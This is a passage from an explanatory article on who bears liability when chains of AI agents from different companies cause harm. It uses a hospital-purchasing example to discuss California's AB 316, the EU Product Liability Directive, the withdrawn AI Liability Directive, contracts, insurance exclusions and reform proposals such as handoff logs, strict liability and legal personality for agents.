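Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would also exclude useful evidence about what an AI system had done. The final text lets defendants present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether other people or organisations were at fault.

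Under these exceptions, the three companies can still dispute who is at fault. The distributor can argue that the hospital should have checked the tablets, and the hospital can argue that the distributor gave the wrong strength. Both may be right, and AB 316 has no rule for dividing the loss between them.

Srinivasan argues that AB 316 also fails to specify which company loses the defence when several companies' agents interact. The law's wording seems to cover every company that developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused the harm. The law is harder to apply when a company blames an agent it neither built nor ran. If the distributor says the hospital's agent caused the injury, a court must decide whether this is the forbidden defence or permitted evidence of the hospital's fault.

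Foreseeability could be an even larger gap. AB 316 bars a developer from arguing that its agent acted on its own, but the developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen how two agents would misunderstand each other. In an agent-only system, these arguments are very similar. AB 316 will change little if courts accept the foreseeability argument whenever agents produce an unusual result.

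### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were careful. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. AI agents already in service by that date generally stay under the older rules.

The member states have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December, and many have been slow. By June, about a third had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's parliament still had no government bill five days before the deadline. Until a country passes its law, people there generally can't rely on the directive in a claim against a private company.

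The directive covers injuries to people much better than losses between businesses.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's injury from the wrong tablets | Yes, if a defective agent caused it | It covers death and personal injury |
| The hospital's 40 frozen vials of vaccine | No | Only people can claim for their damage, and the vials were purely professional property |
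| Two euros too much for each box of gloves | No | It does not cover purely financial losses |
| A patient's private health diary, deleted by a faulty agent | Yes | It covers data that people do not use professionally |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction and reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive would not help a client who lost only money.

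The rules on evidence may matter most to an injured patient. Once the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court orders the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose this evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

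If the patient proves a defect and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient needs to show only that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The lower standard could be important in a chain of agents, where software can often provide evidence of which agent failed but seldom proof.

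The duty to disclose applies to the defendant, usually a manufacturer, importer or other supplier of the product. The distributor's logs may show where the wrong strength came from, but if the distributor only rents its sales agent, the patient would have to sue the agent's developer, which may not have those logs. The distributor counts as a manufacturer if it built the agent for its own use, and may count as one if it put its own name on the agent or substantially modified it.

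The directive partly covers agents that interact while running. In judging whether a product is defective, a court considers the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. A firm that sells a purchasing agent knows it will deal with sales agents. If the purchasing agent accepts whatever strength a sales agent states, a court could find it defective, even though another company's agent made the original error. The developer also can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to the distributor's mistake.

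But the developer is liable for another company's component only if it integrated the component itself or allowed someone else to do so. A sales agent that its product happened to interact with would probably not count as such a component. The developer can also avoid liability by proving that, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, nobody could have discovered the defect. Developers may raise this defence when two agents fail together in a way that no test had produced.

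### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The directive would have covered companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a patient who accuses the hospital or the distributor of carelessness has to rely on ordinary national rules.

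The debate reopened in 2026, partly because of incidents involving agents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach. A week later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the groups supporting the Commission's president disagreed about bringing back AI liability rules. A Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

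### Shifting the loss by contract

Contracts can spare companies from having to find out which agent was at fault. Suppose the supply contract promises vaccine that has stayed between 2 and 8 degrees. The hospital then has to show only that the vials arrived frozen, and the distributor must compensate it whichever agent made the mistake. The distributor can claim from the freight company in turn if their contract promised the same temperature range. If the sales agent asked only for a truck that would "keep the goods cold", the distributor may have to bear the loss itself. Each company can protect itself by getting its own supplier or carrier to promise what it promised its customer.

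The hospital will find it harder to recover money from the developer of its own agent. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that suppliers typically provide software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy. Any promise to cover claims by outsiders is usually limited to intellectual property. Many contracts also exclude lost profits and indirect losses, and cap liability for other losses at the fees the customer has paid.

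If the hospital pays 12,000 euros a year for its ordering agent and one wrong order costs it 50,000, it can recover at most 12,000 under such a cap, and nothing if the contract treats the loss as indirect. Frankfurt Kurnit also expects vendors to require a human in the loop by contract. A hospital that let the agent run unattended would then already be in breach when an order went wrong.

Clifford Chance recommends negotiating for higher liability caps, wider promises of compensation and access to the agent's logs, but a customer buying a standard product may have little bargaining power. The hospital could then limit what the agent is allowed to do, so that its worst likely error costs no more than the developer would pay.

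None of these terms binds the patient. Under the new EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. Some legal systems also prevent companies from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence.

### Insurance and its exclusions

Liability insurance can pay what the hospital owes, which makes the patient more likely to receive the money, but it doesn't settle which company was at fault. An insurer that has paid usually takes over its customer's claims against other companies, so the hospital's insurer may argue with the distributor's insurer about the same missing message.

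The policy may also exclude generative AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for it, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk, to general liability policies. A hospital's policy with such an exclusion might cover an error by a purchasing clerk but not the same error by an AI agent.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because many customers may use the same model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a one in 1,000 chance per year of losing a million euros. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about a million euros a year. If a single fault would hit them all at once, the average is the same, but the insurer has to pay a billion euros in the year it happens. The insurer would need to limit its total payments, hold far more capital or refuse the business.

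### Proposals for reform

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log of every handoff between agents and an identity linking each agent to its developer. Nearly every legal rule described here would work better with this evidence. The main objection is that the logs would contain confidential data, and investigators might still not be able to tell from them which step caused the harm.

Legislators could also presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. Srinivasan lists this option alongside joint liability and shares based on fault. The presumption would suit a supervisor agent that chooses and directs several specialists. In the hospital's purchase, though, the ordering agent chose the distributor and the distributor's agent chose the freight company, so neither coordinated the whole purchase. The presumption could also make a developer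 pay for harm caused by the hospital's reckless settings, and some developers might divide the coordination among several agents to avoid it.

Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that legal duties should follow from an organisation's decision to let an agent act without prior review. They also want the organisations involved to allocate responsibility explicitly in advance. Strict liability would go further by making a deployer pay for harm its agent caused, however careful the deployer had been.

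Strict liability would change which tasks are worth automating. Suppose an agent saves the hospital 5 euros per order but, even with every reasonable precaution, causes patients an average of 10 euros of harm. Under negligence law, the hospital owes nothing for that harm because it was careful, so it has a reason to use the agent. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm, lose 5 euros on each order, and stop using the agent. The main objection is that the hospital would also pay for harm from hidden defects in a model it can't inspect. It might return to a manual process that injures more patients if it had to pay for fewer of those injuries. The patient would still need to know whose agent caused the harm, unless the law made all three deployers liable together.

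Compulsory insurance, like that for cars, would address the risk that a liable company can't pay. But insurers may refuse to sell the cover if they fear that one faulty model could affect thousands of customers at once, and a duty to insure could then amount to a ban on using agents. A compensation fund is an alternative. The EU directive already lets member states use such schemes for people who can't recover from any liable company, preferably without public money.

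Some would give agents legal personality, so that an agent could own money, make contracts and be sued, as a company can. The patient could then sue the sales agent without proving a case against its owner. But the distributor might put only 1,000 euros in the agent's account and refuse to pay more. The California Senate analysis quotes a legal scholar's warning that companies which profit from AI could avoid liability in this way. UNCITRAL's guide treats automated systems as tools without legal personality. A law could require each agent to hold enough money or insurance to pay for the harm it might cause, but legislators could impose the same requirement on the distributor without making the agent a legal person.

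The opposite view is that existing law is good enough. UNCITRAL assumes that courts can deal with unexpected outputs under contract law, and its drafters thought a special rule could do harm by interfering with it. The Air Canada decision and the lack of successful defences based on an AI's autonomy in California also suggest that judges can hold companies responsible for their software without new laws.

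The Air Canada case involved one company and one chatbot, so it shows little about a chain of companies. Ordinary contract law would probably still protect the hospital, which can claim for the frozen vaccine from the distributor without tracing the error. The patient is in a much weaker position and may have to obtain and analyse three companies' records before knowing whom to sue. Extending the EU's disclosure rules to companies that run agents would reduce this problem without making a careful hospital pay for every mistake its agent makes.
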